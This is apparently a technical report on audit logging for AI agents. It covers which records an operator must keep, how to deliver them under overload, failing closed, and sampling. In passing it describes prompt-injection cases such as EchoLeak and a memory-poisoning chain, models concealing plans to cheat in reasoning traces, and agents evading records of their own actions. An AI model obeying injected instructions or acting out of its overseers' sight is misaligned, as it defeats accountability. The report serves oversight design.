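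An auditor doesn't need a context snapshot to establish whether a refund had approval, but may need one to find hidden instructions that caused the refund. Brömme writes that after a suspected attack of this kind, an organization may have to show what external content the agent accessed, what instructions that content contained, and which policy checks and actions followed.

EchoLeak, which Microsoft has since fixed, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email with hidden instructions make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues found that the public advisories described what happened but left out the information needed to establish how and why Copilot followed the instructions. For that, they would want the email itself, the intermediate prompts and Copilot's outputs.

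An operator may not need to store the whole snapshot each time. Much of it may be fixed instructions, so the operator could store a version identifier for those, along with the customer's messages and the retrieved documents. This works if the operator can reconstruct the snapshot exactly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that reconstructing what an agent saw can be hard because different parts of its context come from different systems.

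**Reasoning traces.** A reasoning trace may be needed to explain why an agent acted, but not to establish whether it had permission to act. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into three groups: the system's design, the agent's surroundings, and errors in how the agent interprets information or makes decisions. Most types of record help identify causes in only one group, but reasoning traces can help with all three. For EchoLeak, a trace might show whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's request or recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

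A reasoning trace is text that the model writes, and it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite research finding that penalizing models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behavior. A trace that sets out a plan to skip the required tests is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a trace without one is poor evidence that the model had no such plan. This makes reasoning traces better for finding the cause of a failure than for proving compliance. An operator that needs only to show who authorized what can drop them.

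Firms cite test results to justify deploying an agent, and those results are hard to check without the evaluation transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle simulated airline customers. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, including answer keys that did not match the agent's policy and ambiguous instructions for the simulated customers. Without those tasks, the average rate of success on all five attempts at a task rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but the logs showed that simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy.

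Which parts of a transcript an operator must keep depends on the question being asked. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agent's steps may be enough to find out what it can do, but deciding whether it cheated also requires its full instructions. Because graders make mistakes, they would keep the agent's submission along with the grader's input, scoring rules and decision. There is more reason to keep reasoning traces from a test than those in a compliance log, since an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considers it. If the firm relies on a test result to justify using an agent, it must keep the transcripts behind that result.

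**The firm needs a record that other records were dropped.** An investigator who finds a gap needs to know whether nothing happened, the pipeline failed or the operator discarded records under its rules. *Auditable Agents* notes that its measure for phases of a task, such as approval or a retry, cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Brömme proposes that the component which judges records' relevance should log each decision with the rule it applied, its reasons and the time. Logging each decision separately would be impractical for 40 million debug lines a day, and Brömme accepts batching or sampling for records of low relevance. The firm must keep at least an hourly summary with the rule's version and the number of records dropped of each type.

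### How much to record

The operator still has to choose the test's questions, and much of the disagreement about logging is over that choice. The 2026 Singapore Consensus takes the broad view that authorized people should be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions as well as its actions, so developers should log inputs and reasoning along with tool calls and results. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend that developers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for both the model and the software around it. The argument for this is that nobody knows before an incident which input will cause it.

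The best objection to this approach is that almost any input could matter to some future question, so it gives little help to an operator that can't keep everything. The operator also accumulates its customers' personal data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* calls for action records that are "minimal enough for privacy". Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and restricting who can read the transcripts, which would reduce the privacy risk but do little to reduce the amount of data kept.

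*Auditable Agents* recommends recording policy-relevant actions, but not every internal state of the model. On this view, an audit determines whether an action complied with a stated policy and who was responsible, and the operator should design its records for that purpose. To address concerns about cost and privacy, the paper recommends recording selectively, limiting fields to those the policies require, and redacting or hashing sensitive content.

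This depends on having the right policies beforehand. A refund prompted by hidden instructions may comply with every policy the firm has written, in which case records designed around those policies won't explain it. A defender could reply that retrieving a document is a policy-relevant action, so the log should include the document's content. That would capture many of the inputs the broader approach would keep, but it would omit the model's reasoning and perhaps a message typed directly into a chat.

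Some products prioritize privacy instead. Grafana's *Data handling and privacy* describes plugins that monitor coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. By default, they send Grafana only metadata: the model, the amount of text processed, tool names and timing. Prompts, tool calls and results stay on the user's side unless the user opts in. Grafana's general developer kit, however, captures prompts and messages as they are. The metadata-only default suits developers who want to monitor usage without sending private code to another company.

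Logging only metadata is a poor default for an audit log. Metadata could show that an agent called the refund tool at 14:05, but not how much it refunded or to whom. Turning on full capture after an incident doesn't recover the missing content, and any local copy may be on the machine where the agent works.

*Auditable Agents* offers the best starting point for actions with effects outside the system, because it identifies specific records whose loss would leave a question unanswered. The operator should also keep inputs where it has to explain individual decisions. It can keep selected fields, such as the recipient and amount of a payment, without keeping the whole conversation. Zhao similarly recommends that independent writers record only the fields that the decision rule needs.

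### A procedure for classifying records

1. List the questions that someone may need to answer. Include the firm's public claims, its internal policies, its legal duties and what an investigator would ask after a wrong action.
2. Write each claim in auditable form, with a policy version, a set of actions, a period, named records and a decision rule. For questions about causes, decide whether the firm must be able to explain every action or only recurring failures.
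3. List the fields needed to settle each question and the records that contain them.
4. Imagine losing each record in turn. If an answer becomes undecidable, the record is mandatory. If only some of its fields matter, split it and keep those.
5. When two records contain the same field, test each one against the records that will actually remain. Either may be dispensable while the other exists, but the firm can't drop both. It needs both if the decision rule depends on comparing them.
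6. Mark any other record that the law requires as mandatory.
7. Classify the rest as disposable. Fix the rule for dropping them in advance, and log what it drops.
8. Repeat the procedure when the model, tools or policies change, and after any investigation that ends without an answer.

For its refunds, the firm might claim that every refund in June had prior authorization under version 12 of its refund policy, for the amount and account that the agent actually used. It also wants to understand recurring errors but has decided that it need not explain every wrong refund, since it can usually correct one. The procedure gives these results:

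| Record | What the firm could not establish without it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization decision, including refusals and the policy version | Whether the refund had approval, and under which rules | Mandatory |
| Tool call with arguments and the model version | What the agent requested, and which model requested it | Mandatory |
| Result | Whether the payment went through | Mandatory |
| Context snapshot | Whether something in the input caused a particular refund | Disposable |
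| Reasoning trace | Part of the explanation for a particular refund | Disposable |
| Debug lines | Nothing on the firm's list | Disposable |
| Hourly summary of dropped records | Whether a gap was deliberate | Mandatory |

The three mandatory records per action still total 2 kB, and the hourly summary adds almost nothing. Whether the context snapshots are mandatory depends on what the firm decides to explain. Promising customers an explanation of every refund would make the snapshots mandatory and raise the mandatory volume from 2 GB to 102 GB a day. Regulation B gives the firm less choice about explaining US credit decisions.

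## Delivering mandatory records when the pipeline is overloaded

Classifying the authorization decision as mandatory does not protect it if the logging pipeline treats it like a debug line. This matters most when records arrive faster than the pipeline can pass them on, because the agents are unusually busy or the network or log server has slowed down.

### Why a full buffer forces a choice

A buffer absorbs the excess for a while. If records arrive at a rate *a* and leave at a lower rate *d*, a buffer with room for *B* records fills up after *B* ÷ (*a* − *d*) seconds. The operator then has three options:

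- block the producer, so that the harness waits for space and the agent slows to the speed of the pipeline;
- drop records and let the agent carry on at full speed;
- stop the system until someone fixes the problem.

Blocking loses no records as long as the buffer survives, but customers have to wait, possibly for hours if the log server is down. Stopping prevents unrecorded actions, but it also prevents all the useful ones.

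A larger buffer only postpones the choice, which is enough if overloads are short. But records spend longer in a larger buffer, and if the buffer is in memory, a crash destroys more of them.

An operator that drops records also has to decide which ones. It can choose by age, regardless of what the records contain. Discarding new records leaves a gap in the log when something unusual is happening, while overwriting the oldest destroys evidence the operator had already collected.

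### How existing systems handle a full buffer

**Linux.** Linux's audit function records security events such as attempts to open a protected file. The kernel, the core of the operating system, holds these events in a buffer until a background program called auditd collects them. According to the manual page *auditctl(8)*, the buffer has room for 64 events by default, and the kernel waits up to 60 seconds for space when it is full. If the buffer is still full after that, a failure setting determines whether the kernel skips the record without reporting it, sends it to the machine's general system log, or deliberately crashes the machine so that nobody can use it after audit events have been lost (Grubb, *AUDIT_SET_FAILURE(3)*, 2015). The general log is the default, but the manual page suggests that secure environments will probably want the crash.

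This setting covers only the kernel. In a mailing-list reply, *What constitutes -f failure?*, Grubb (2013) pointed out that auditd has its own error settings. An operator who has configured the kernel to crash the machine therefore still has to decide what auditd should do when its disk fills up.

**Common Criteria.** The Common Criteria (2022) are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Their FAU_STG family of requirements deals with the storage of audit data. FAU_STG.4 requires a product to act when storage passes a set limit, and FAU_STG.5 requires it to act when storage is full. For a full store, whoever specifies the product chooses one of these responses and may add others:

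- ignore the events that would have produced records;
- prevent those events, except when an authorized user with special rights causes them;
- overwrite the oldest records.

The first and third fail open, and the second fails closed. The second's exception presumably exists so that an administrator can log in and free up space. An AI agent should not have those special rights, because it could then keep acting without being recorded.

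FAU_STG.3 is closer to what a firm needs for mandatory records. It requires the product to preserve a stated amount of audit data through a full disk, a failure or an attack, but it covers only data already in storage.

**NIST SP 800-53.** *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control AU-5 requires an organization to alert named staff within a set time when audit logging fails, and to take any further actions it has chosen. These can range from shutting down the system to overwriting the oldest records, and the organization may choose to do nothing beyond the alert.

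AU-5 also has five optional enhancements. One calls for a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation when logging fails, unless another way of logging is available. Another calls for a backup way of logging, which may cover only part of what the main log records. CSF Tools' *AU-5* shows that the shutdown enhancement is in none of NIST's baseline sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. The high baseline does include warnings that storage is filling up, as well as real-time alerts. For cloud services that handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, the FedRAMP program sets AU-5's further action as "overwrite oldest record", according to Cloudaware's *AU-5 Response to Audit Logging Process Failures (L)(M)(H)*. A firm can therefore comply with AU-5 and still lose mandatory records, so compliance is poor evidence that a log is complete.

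**OpenTelemetry.** Many firms collect logs and performance data with software from the open-source project OpenTelemetry. Its *Logs SDK* specification, which covers the part that runs inside an application, includes a batch processor that queues records and sends them in groups. By default, the queue holds 2,048 records, and the processor drops any that arrive when the queue is full. If all of the firm's records passed through one such queue, a network failure at an average time of day would fill it in about four seconds.

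The specification also advises that the function that accepts a record should not block the application or raise an error, and the function returns no value. This is sensible for performance data, because a shop shouldn't have to stop selling when its monitoring is slow. But a harness using the standard function gets no confirmation that a record was delivered, so it can't fail closed when one wasn't.

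Some versions can block when the queue is full instead of dropping records. Debian's *batch_span_processor.go*, a copy of OpenTelemetry's code for the Go language, has a setting for this called BlockOnQueueFull. It applies to the whole queue of spans, which are records of timed operations within a trace, so turning it on would make an agent wait for space for a debug line just as it would for an authorization decision.

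ApeiroRA, a project working with OpenTelemetry on audit logging, notes that OpenTelemetry does not guarantee delivery of audit logs, although software providers have to guarantee that these logs are complete. Operators who send mandatory records through OpenTelemetry's default settings should assume that they will lose some of them during an overload.

### A worked overload

Suppose a pricing error leads thousands of customers to ask for refunds at once. The firm's agents, which usually produce about 520 records a second, now produce 6,000. The pipeline can send only 4,000 a second, so the other 2,000 go into a buffer, which has room for 60,000 and fills in 30 seconds. If the rush ends before then, the firm loses no records, and the buffer empties within about 17 seconds of traffic returning to normal.

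If the rush continues, the pipeline loses 2,000 of every 6,000 records. A single shared queue that ignores record type loses a third of every class. The agents take about 133 actions a second, which produce 400 mandatory records, and the queue loses about 133 of those.

The effect on actions is worse than the loss rate suggests, because an auditor needs all three mandatory records. Each record survives with probability 2/3. If the losses are independent, all three survive with probability

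(2/3)³ = 8/27 ≈ 30%.

About 70% of actions therefore lack at least one mandatory record, even though the pipeline delivers two-thirds of all records. Over a ten-minute rush, the queue would be full for 570 seconds. The agents would take 76,000 actions in that time, and about 53,500 of them would lack at least one mandatory record.

Assuming that records are lost independently is a simplification, because a full queue may discard them in runs. An action that finishes within a few milliseconds might then lose all three of its records or none. At the same average loss rate, 67% of actions would have complete records if each action's three records always survived or disappeared together, but none would if every action lost exactly one. An operator therefore can't infer from the average loss rate how many actions remain auditable.

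The firm can avoid the problem by reserving capacity for 400 mandatory records a second, out of the pipeline's total of 4,000. That leaves room for 3,600 of the 5,600 disposable records that arrive each second.

| | One shared queue | 400 a second reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory records lost per second | 133 of 400 (33%) | 0 |
| Disposable records lost per second | 1,867 of 5,600 (33%) | 2,000 of 5,600 (36%) |
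| Actions with all three mandatory records | 30% if losses are independent | 100% |

Saving every mandatory record raises the loss of disposable records from 33% to about 36%. The increase is small because only one record in 15 is mandatory. It is even smaller if the pipeline is limited by bytes, since mandatory records make up less than 2% of the volume. If the pipeline could carry two-thirds of the bytes, saving every mandatory record would raise the loss of disposable data from 33.3% to 33.9%.

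The firm can also decide which disposable records to drop first. If it drops only debug lines, it loses 2,000 of the 5,333 that arrive each second and keeps every context snapshot and reasoning trace. This works if the pipeline's limit is on the number of records. If the limit is on bytes, dropping debug lines frees little space, and the firm has to drop snapshots, each of which takes up as much space as the mandatory records of 50 actions.

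Reserving exactly 400 records a second leaves no margin, because agents produce records at an uneven rate and a queue whose capacity only just matches its average load gets longer over time. The firm could reserve 600 a second and let disposable records use any capacity that mandatory records leave free. The simplest way to do this is a priority queue, which sends a disposable record only when no mandatory record is waiting. Total capacity stays at 4,000 a second, so the firm still loses about 36% of disposable records on average.

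Reserved capacity can't help if mandatory records alone exceed what the pipeline can send. In this example, that would happen above 1,333 actions a second, ten times the rate of the rush. The firm would then have to slow the agents down or stop them.

### Separate queues for each class

Each class of record needs its own buffer space, because giving mandatory records priority when they leave a queue is not enough if disposable records have already filled it. The same applies at every later stage. If the harness keeps two queues but the next program in the pipeline merges them, the shared queue can again lose a third of each class.

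In *OTEL Connector*, ApeiroRA's developers propose this separation for OpenTelemetry, with a dedicated audit-log pipeline that runs alongside the ordinary one and stores its queue permanently. The pipeline must not modify audit records, and the first version does not batch them.

Separating mandatory records from the rest also makes it possible to keep them through long outages. The firm produces 2 GB of mandatory records a day, so a 60 GB disk could hold them for 30 days while the log server was unreachable. The same disk would fill up in half a day if it had to hold every record.

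The component that creates a record should assign its class, since later components may not be able to determine its purpose. The firm should treat a record with a missing or unknown class as mandatory until someone has checked it, so that a programming mistake wastes some capacity instead of destroying evidence.

### Acknowledgements, retries and duplicates

A sender has to keep its copy of a record until the receiver acknowledges it, so that a network fault doesn't lose the record. OpenTelemetry's protocol for exchanging data supports this. The *OTLP Specification 1.11.0* defines it as a request/response protocol, in which the server answers each batch a client sends.

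The harness may send a record to a collector, a program that gathers records from many sources and forwards them. The collector's acknowledgement shows that it received the record, but the record may now exist only in the collector's memory. For a mandatory record, the harness should wait for confirmation that the record is in permanent storage on another machine.

If no acknowledgement arrives, the sender can't tell whether the record or the acknowledgement got lost. It can give up, which may lose the record (at-most-once delivery), or try again, which may create a duplicate (at-least-once delivery). Audit logs need at-least-once delivery, because a reader can remove a duplicate but can't restore a missing record.

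The log server must be able to recognize duplicates. Two identical records of a $100 refund could mean that the agent issued the refund twice or that the sender sent one record twice. If the harness gives each record a unique identifier when it creates the record, and every retry reuses that identifier, the log server can discard the extra copy.

Retries also add to the load on a server that may already be overloaded. The collector therefore waits longer after each failed attempt and varies the wait at random, so that many senders don't all retry at once. According to OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency*, it gives up on a record after five minutes by default. Its queue often has room for 1,000 batches. At 512 records per batch, that is enough for about 16 minutes of the firm's average traffic, but only 85 seconds of the rush. In an outage during average traffic, the collector would therefore start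 discarding records at the five-minute limit, while most of its queue was still empty. For mandatory records, the firm should remove the time limit so that only the size of the disk limits how long the collector keeps trying.

### Writing to disk

By default, the collector's queue is in memory, and a crash erases it. The collector can instead write each record to a file, called a write-ahead log, before sending it. After a crash, it reads the file and resumes. *Resiliency* lists the cases in which records are still lost, including a failed disk, a full disk and an outage longer than the retry limit. For greater protection, it suggests a message queue such as Kafka, a separate system that stores records until the receiver is ready for them. Kafka can fail too, so the sender still needs its own buffer.

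A power failure can destroy a record that a program has already written to a file, because operating systems usually keep new data in memory for a short time before writing it to disk. A forced write makes the program wait until the data is on the disk. If a forced write takes 5 milliseconds, a program that forces each record separately can save 200 records a second, half of what the firm needs during the rush. Forcing ten records at a time raises this to 2,000 a second, and each record waits only a few milliseconds longer.

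Programs writing to the same file at once can also destroy each other's records. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) found that two concurrent writers silently lost 9.66% of records and eight lost 31.32%.

The harness can either wait for each record to be saved or continue and learn of any failure later. ApeiroRA's *Tier-1 Audit Log Processing and Security Proposals* says that waiting gives the application a clear result for every record, makes the order of events easier to follow, and reveals failures quickly. *Resiliency* warns that queues between an application and its local collector can harm the application when the collector is unavailable. Each point is right for a different kind of record, so the firm's agents should wait for mandatory records to be saved but never for debug lines.

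### Why an action and its record can come apart

Even a perfect pipeline can't guarantee that every action has a record. When a database controls two changes, it can make them atomic, meaning that either both happen or neither does. But the firm's refund happens at a payment provider and the record is in the firm's log, so no single system controls both.

If the harness pays a refund and crashes before it writes the record, the log omits a real refund. Writing the record first doesn't solve this, because a crash before payment leaves a record of a refund that never happened. Protocols exist for coordinating separate systems, but they require the outside system to take part, and a mail server doesn't wait for the firm's log to be ready before sending an email.

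The harness can, however, make the gap visible by writing two records. Before the action, it writes an intent record stating what it is about to do and waits for confirmation that the record is safely stored. After the action, it writes an outcome record with the same identifier.

| Intent record | Outcome record | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | The agent attempted the action, and the result is known |
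| Present | Missing | The action may or may not have happened |
| Missing | Present | The pipeline lost a record, or the harness acted too early |
| Missing | Missing | Either no action occurred or it bypassed the harness |

The firm's records already fit this pattern, so it needs no extra ones. The authorization decision and the tool call show the intent, and the result shows the outcome. The firm only has to make sure that the first two are safely stored before the harness calls the payment system.

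An intent without an outcome needs follow-up. If the harness includes the identifier in its payment request, a separate program can look for intents that have had no outcome for, say, ten minutes and query the provider for the result. Until the provider answers, the program should record "unknown" rather than "failed", because "failed" could lead an agent to pay the refund a second time.

### The argument for failing closed

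If the harness can't save the intent record, it has to decide whether to act anyway. The argument for stopping has four premises:

1. If a system keeps working after its audit log has failed, it can take actions that nobody can trace afterwards.
2. The operator will need to account for some of those actions.
3. No other source can supply the missing records.
4. An unrecorded action does more harm than a delayed one.

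If all four hold, the system should not act until logging works again.

The first premise, that an audit failure leaves no record for later forensic analysis, comes from the US Defense Department's security configuration rules for individual products. STIG Viewer (2019), which republishes the rules, gives this as the reason for responding to an audit failure. The premise is false if a backup log takes over, which is why NIST's shutdown enhancement makes an exception when there is a backup log.

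The second premise is true of refunds because the firm has chosen to be able to show that each one was authorized. CIP's guideline for industrial systems, *CR2.10 Response to audit process failure*, adds that without a suitable response to such a failure, an attack can go unnoticed and investigators may be unable to tell whether it led to a breach.

The third is only partly true. The payment provider's ledger would show the payment, but not who approved it or under which policy version. The firm could not rebuild the authorization decision from any outside source.

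Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. For a device that blocks attacks on a network, acting without a record is clearly better than not acting. STIG Viewer's *Trend Micro TippingPoint IDPS Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2024) covers such a device and advises against shutting it down when auditing fails, except as a last resort, because the network needs continuous protection. Instead, the device overwrites its oldest logs once it holds at least 30 million events.

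The rules for Microsoft's SQL Server database, as reproduced in ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur*, require the database to shut down when auditing fails, unless availability is paramount. In that case, it must keep running and preferably overwrite the oldest records; if it loses contact with a central log server, it must queue records locally and synchronize them later. According to ATO Pathways, the application's owner decides which case applies, with the agreement of the official who authorizes the system.

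The availability objection is serious for the firm too. Suppose its log server works 99.9% of the time. If every action needed the server's confirmation, one in a thousand of the firm's actions, or about 365,000 a year, would be attempted during an outage. A shutdown would also let a small fault in the logging system stop the whole business, and an attacker might cause that fault.

OpenBao, a program that stores passwords and cryptographic keys, can send audit records to several destinations and denies a request if none of them accepts the record. GitLab wanted to stream these records over a network but worried that network faults would block requests, so it considered adding a queue that would let requests continue during a fault. The queue would be in memory by default, so a crash could erase the records in it. A queue on disk would reduce that risk.

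### Failing closed only for consequential actions

The best reply to the availability objection is that only agents' consequential actions need to fail closed. NIST's shutdown enhancement similarly allows a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation.

For each type of action, the operator has to compare the harm from delaying it with the harm from being unable to account for it later. How much the action changes is a useful guide, but it isn't sufficient. Reading an order history changes nothing and can usually go ahead unrecorded, but the firm would certainly want to know who read a thousand customers' medical files, even though that changes nothing either. Some consequential actions, such as stopping a suspected fraud, are urgent enough that delay is the greater danger.

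| Action | If its mandatory records can't be saved | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund | Wait | A short delay does little harm, and the authorization can't be rebuilt later |
| Email a document to an outside address | Wait | Nobody can recall the email |
| Look up one order | Proceed and count the loss | The lookup changes nothing and exposes little |
| Export many customer records | Wait | The export could be a serious data breach |
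| Freeze an account during a suspected fraud | Proceed and alert staff | Delay could be costly, and staff can reverse the freeze |

The firm should decide in advance which actions need a record and enforce those decisions in the harness. An agent that is trying to finish a task may not reliably judge whether its own action needs one.

With a local queue, the agents would rarely have to wait. When the log server becomes unreachable, the harness saves mandatory records to the 60 GB disk and alerts staff. The agents continue working, and refunds stop only when the disk is nearly full. The remaining risk is that the only copy of a record may be within the agent's reach for up to 30 days. The firm should therefore keep the queue on a machine that the agent can't reach, or set a shorter limit, such as an hour, for its riskiest actions.

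Failing closed works only for records written before the action. By the time the harness fails to save the result of a refund, the money has already moved. The harness can still hold back further refunds until that result is saved, and the intent record will show that the refund needs checking.

### Accounting for accidental loss

Some records will still be lost, and the operator has to detect and report the loss. The simplest method is a drop counter, a running total of the records that a component has discarded. The Linux kernel keeps one, which the *auditctl* command displays as "lost". OpenTelemetry's collector reports its queue length and failed deliveries, so staff can often see an overload developing before any records are lost.

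A drop counter has to survive the fault that caused the loss. Materialize's *batch log processor.rs*, a copy of OpenTelemetry's Rust code, counts the log records it drops and reports the total when the program shuts down. If the program crashes, the total may be lost too. An administrator can also reset the Linux counter. The firm should therefore send each counter's value to the log server every minute or so, as a mandatory record.

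Drop counters also miss any loss that the component doesn't notice, such as records that a crash wipes from memory. Sequence numbers can reveal those. The harness numbers its mandatory records 1, 2, 3 and so on, and if the log server receives 1041, 1042 and 1045, it knows that two are missing. Three details matter:

- The harness must assign the number before the record enters any queue. If a later component assigns it, records lost before that point leave no gap.
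- Mandatory records need their own sequence. If they share one with debug lines, every overload leaves thousands of gaps, and nobody can tell which of them matter.
- Each run of the harness needs its own identifier, because the numbers may start again at 1 after a restart.

Sequence numbers alone don't reveal a loss at the end of a run. If the harness sends records 1 to 500 and the last 20 disappear, the server receives an unbroken series up to 480. The hourly counts that the firm already collects will reveal the loss if they include the last number assigned. If a crash prevents a final count, the firm should treat the end of that run as uncertain and check it against outside sources such as the payment provider's ledger.

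Together the two methods let the firm account for every mandatory record. In an average hour, the agents produce 125,000 of them. Suppose that after removing duplicates the log server has 124,990, and the drop counters show seven discarded, which leaves three unexplained. The firm can identify all ten by their sequence numbers, find the actions they belonged to from the records on either side, and ask the payment provider about any refunds. The report should list the seven and the three separately, because the firm needs more capacity to avoid drops like the seven, while the three point to a fault that nobody has found.

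## Sampling, shortening and dropping disposable records

An operator may discard disposable records even when the pipeline has room for all of them, usually to save money. The savings depend on what each type of record costs to send and store.

### What keeping everything costs

If the firm in the example keeps every record for a year, it holds 43.8 TB, of which the mandatory records take up 0.73 TB. AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch* gives prices for the logging service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In the US East region, sending a gigabyte of logs to the service costs $0.50 and storing a compressed gigabyte costs $0.03 a month. One of the page's examples assumes that logs shrink to a fifth of their size. On that assumption, the firm's yearly bill, once it holds a full year of records, is:

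| Records | Volume per year | Ingestion | Storage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 0.73 TB | $365 | $53 | $418 |
| Context snapshots | 36.5 TB | $18,250 | $2,628 | $20,878 |
| Reasoning traces | 3.65 TB | $1,825 | $263 | $2,088 |
| Debug lines | 2.92 TB | $1,460 | $210 | $1,670 |
| All records | 43.8 TB | $21,900 | $3,154 | $25,054 |

Most of the bill is for ingestion. AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Costs* points out that keeping a gigabyte for a year costs less than ingesting it once. Deleting the snapshots after 30 days would therefore save the firm only about $2,400 a year, while ingesting only a tenth of them would save about $18,800.

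The compression ratio is uncertain. In another AWS example, 72 TB of logs compress to 30 TB. At that ratio, the firm's storage would cost about $6,600 a year instead of $3,154.

For logs that a firm must keep for years, AWS re:Post recommends Amazon's general storage service, S3. Its cheapest archive class costs about $0.001 per gigabyte a month, so holding a full year of uncompressed records would cost around $520 a year. According to AWS's *Amazon S3*, AWS bills at least 180 days of storage in that class, even if the customer deletes the data after 30, and adds 40 KB of billable metadata to each archived object. If the firm archived its 3 million daily mandatory records as separate objects, it would pay for 120 GB of metadata a day on top of 2 GB of records, so it should bundle them into large files first.

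At CloudWatch's prices, keeping everything costs the firm less than a hundredth of a cent per action. A firm with 100 times as many actions would pay about $2.5 million a year, close to the average logging budget in Dynatrace's *The State of Log Management 2026* (2026), a survey of 450 senior leaders responsible for logs at companies with revenues of at least $750 million.

Nearly half of the organizations in a survey commissioned by Dynatrace discarded some logs or never collected them, and these organizations excluded an average of 86% of their log data. Dynatrace's *State of Log Management in 2026* (2026) rounds the share to 50% and adds that they did this even after filtering and aggregating their logs. Dynatrace sells log management software, so it benefits if readers conclude that existing tools are failing. One headline finding in its announcement leaves out the "nearly half", which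 makes the 86% look like an average for all organizations. The 86% covers data excluded from ingestion, storage or analysis, so some of it may still exist. The survey is reasonable evidence that large companies discard many logs, but the published findings don't show how many of those logs an investigator would have needed.

### Sampling before or after the outcome is known

The simplest way to sample is to decide at the start of a trace whether to keep it, which OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* calls head sampling. For example, the harness might keep a random 10% of traces. This takes almost no computing power, but the task's outcome isn't known yet, so the harness discards 90% of failures as well as successes.

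In tail sampling, the sampler waits until a trace is complete or nearly complete before deciding whether to keep it. It can then keep every trace that contains an error, a refusal or a refund above $500, and 1% of the rest. While it waits, it has to hold the records of every unfinished trace. The firm produces about 1.4 MB of records a second, so holding ten minutes of them takes less than 1 GB. If its agents worked on tasks for eight hours, the sampler would need about 40 GB. OpenTelemetry warns that tail sampling can require dozens or even hundreds of machines in large systems, and that an overloaded sampler may have to switch to a simpler method.

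Tail sampling also works only for problems that are visible when the trace ends. A refund prompted by hidden instructions looks normal at that point, so if the customer's bank queries it three weeks later, the sampler will probably have discarded the snapshot.

Whichever method the firm uses, the mandatory records should bypass the sampler, and the firm should keep or drop the rest of a trace as a unit. Suppose a task takes five actions, each with a context snapshot and a reasoning trace. If the sampler gives each of these ten records its own 10% chance of being kept, it keeps all ten in one task out of 10 billion. If it makes one decision for all ten, it keeps them all in one task out of ten, and the firm stores the same amount on average.

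Several components can make the same decision without consulting each other if they share a random number. In the scheme that OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* specifies, this number usually comes from the last 56 bits of the trace identifier. A component that wants to keep a fraction *p* of traces calculates

threshold = (1 − *p*) × 2⁵⁶

and keeps a trace if its number is at least as high as the threshold. Any trace that passes at 10% also passes at 50%. The firm could therefore keep the reasoning for half of its traces and the bulkier snapshots for a tenth, and every trace with snapshots would have its reasoning too. This assumes that the agent can't choose or predict the number.

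Some failures span more than one trace. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that reads a web page containing a hidden instruction. The page is so long that the harness replaces the agent's context with a shorter version, which omits a restriction set by the user. The agent saves some of the page to its memory, and in a later session it retrieves that text and takes a prohibited action. If the firm samples the two sessions independently at 10%, it has a 1% chance of keeping both. OpenTelemetry lets a group of traces share one random number, which would raise this chance to 10%, but the harness would have to store the number with the memory entry for the later session to reuse.

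### Estimating totals from a sample

Sampled records can give an unbiased estimate of a total, one that would average out to the true figure over many samples, if each record includes the probability with which the sampler kept it. A trace kept with probability *p* counts as 1 ÷ *p* traces. If a trace contributes *x* to the true total, it adds *x* ÷ *p* to the estimate with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is *p* × (*x* ÷ *p*) = *x*. In one example from OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling*, the recorded threshold corresponds to a sampling probability of 25%, so each kept item represents four.

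Suppose the firm wants to know how many of a day's million traces involved an outdated refund policy. For simplicity, each action is its own trace. The sampler kept all 20,000 failed traces and 1% of the 980,000 successful ones:

| | Traces | Kept | Kept traces with the outdated policy | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 20,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Successful | 980,000 | 9,800 | 98 | 100 | 9,800 |
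| All | 1,000,000 | 29,800 | 2,098 | | 11,800 |

The estimate is 11,800 traces, or about 1.2%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 1,900 traces. An analyst who ignored the sampling rates would divide 2,098 by 29,800 and report 7%, because failures are heavily overrepresented in the sample.

The recorded sampling rate also has to stay correct. If the collector halves the sample during a busy hour without updating the rate, the estimates for that hour will be about half their true value. Traces that an engineer saved because they looked interesting have no known probability of selection, so they can't be used to estimate totals, although each is still evidence of what happened in its task.

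### Incidents that a sample misses

According to OpenTelemetry, a sample of 1% or less often represents a high-volume system very accurately. This is true of averages and common failures, but an investigator usually wants particular traces. If an incident consists of *k* traces and the sampler keeps each with an independent probability *p*, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

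| Traces in the incident | Chance of keeping at least one at 1% | Chance at 10% | Rate needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% | 63% |
| 30 | 26% | 96% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | Nearly 100% | 1% |

For an incident of three traces, a 1% sample is almost useless, and a rate high enough to be useful saves little money. Even the 63% rate gives only a 25% chance of keeping all three traces. Raising that chance to 95% requires a rate of about 98%.

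Samples are also poor evidence that something never happened. If 10,000 traces sampled from a million contain no violations, the full million could easily contain 100. Even if it contained 300, a sample of that size would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

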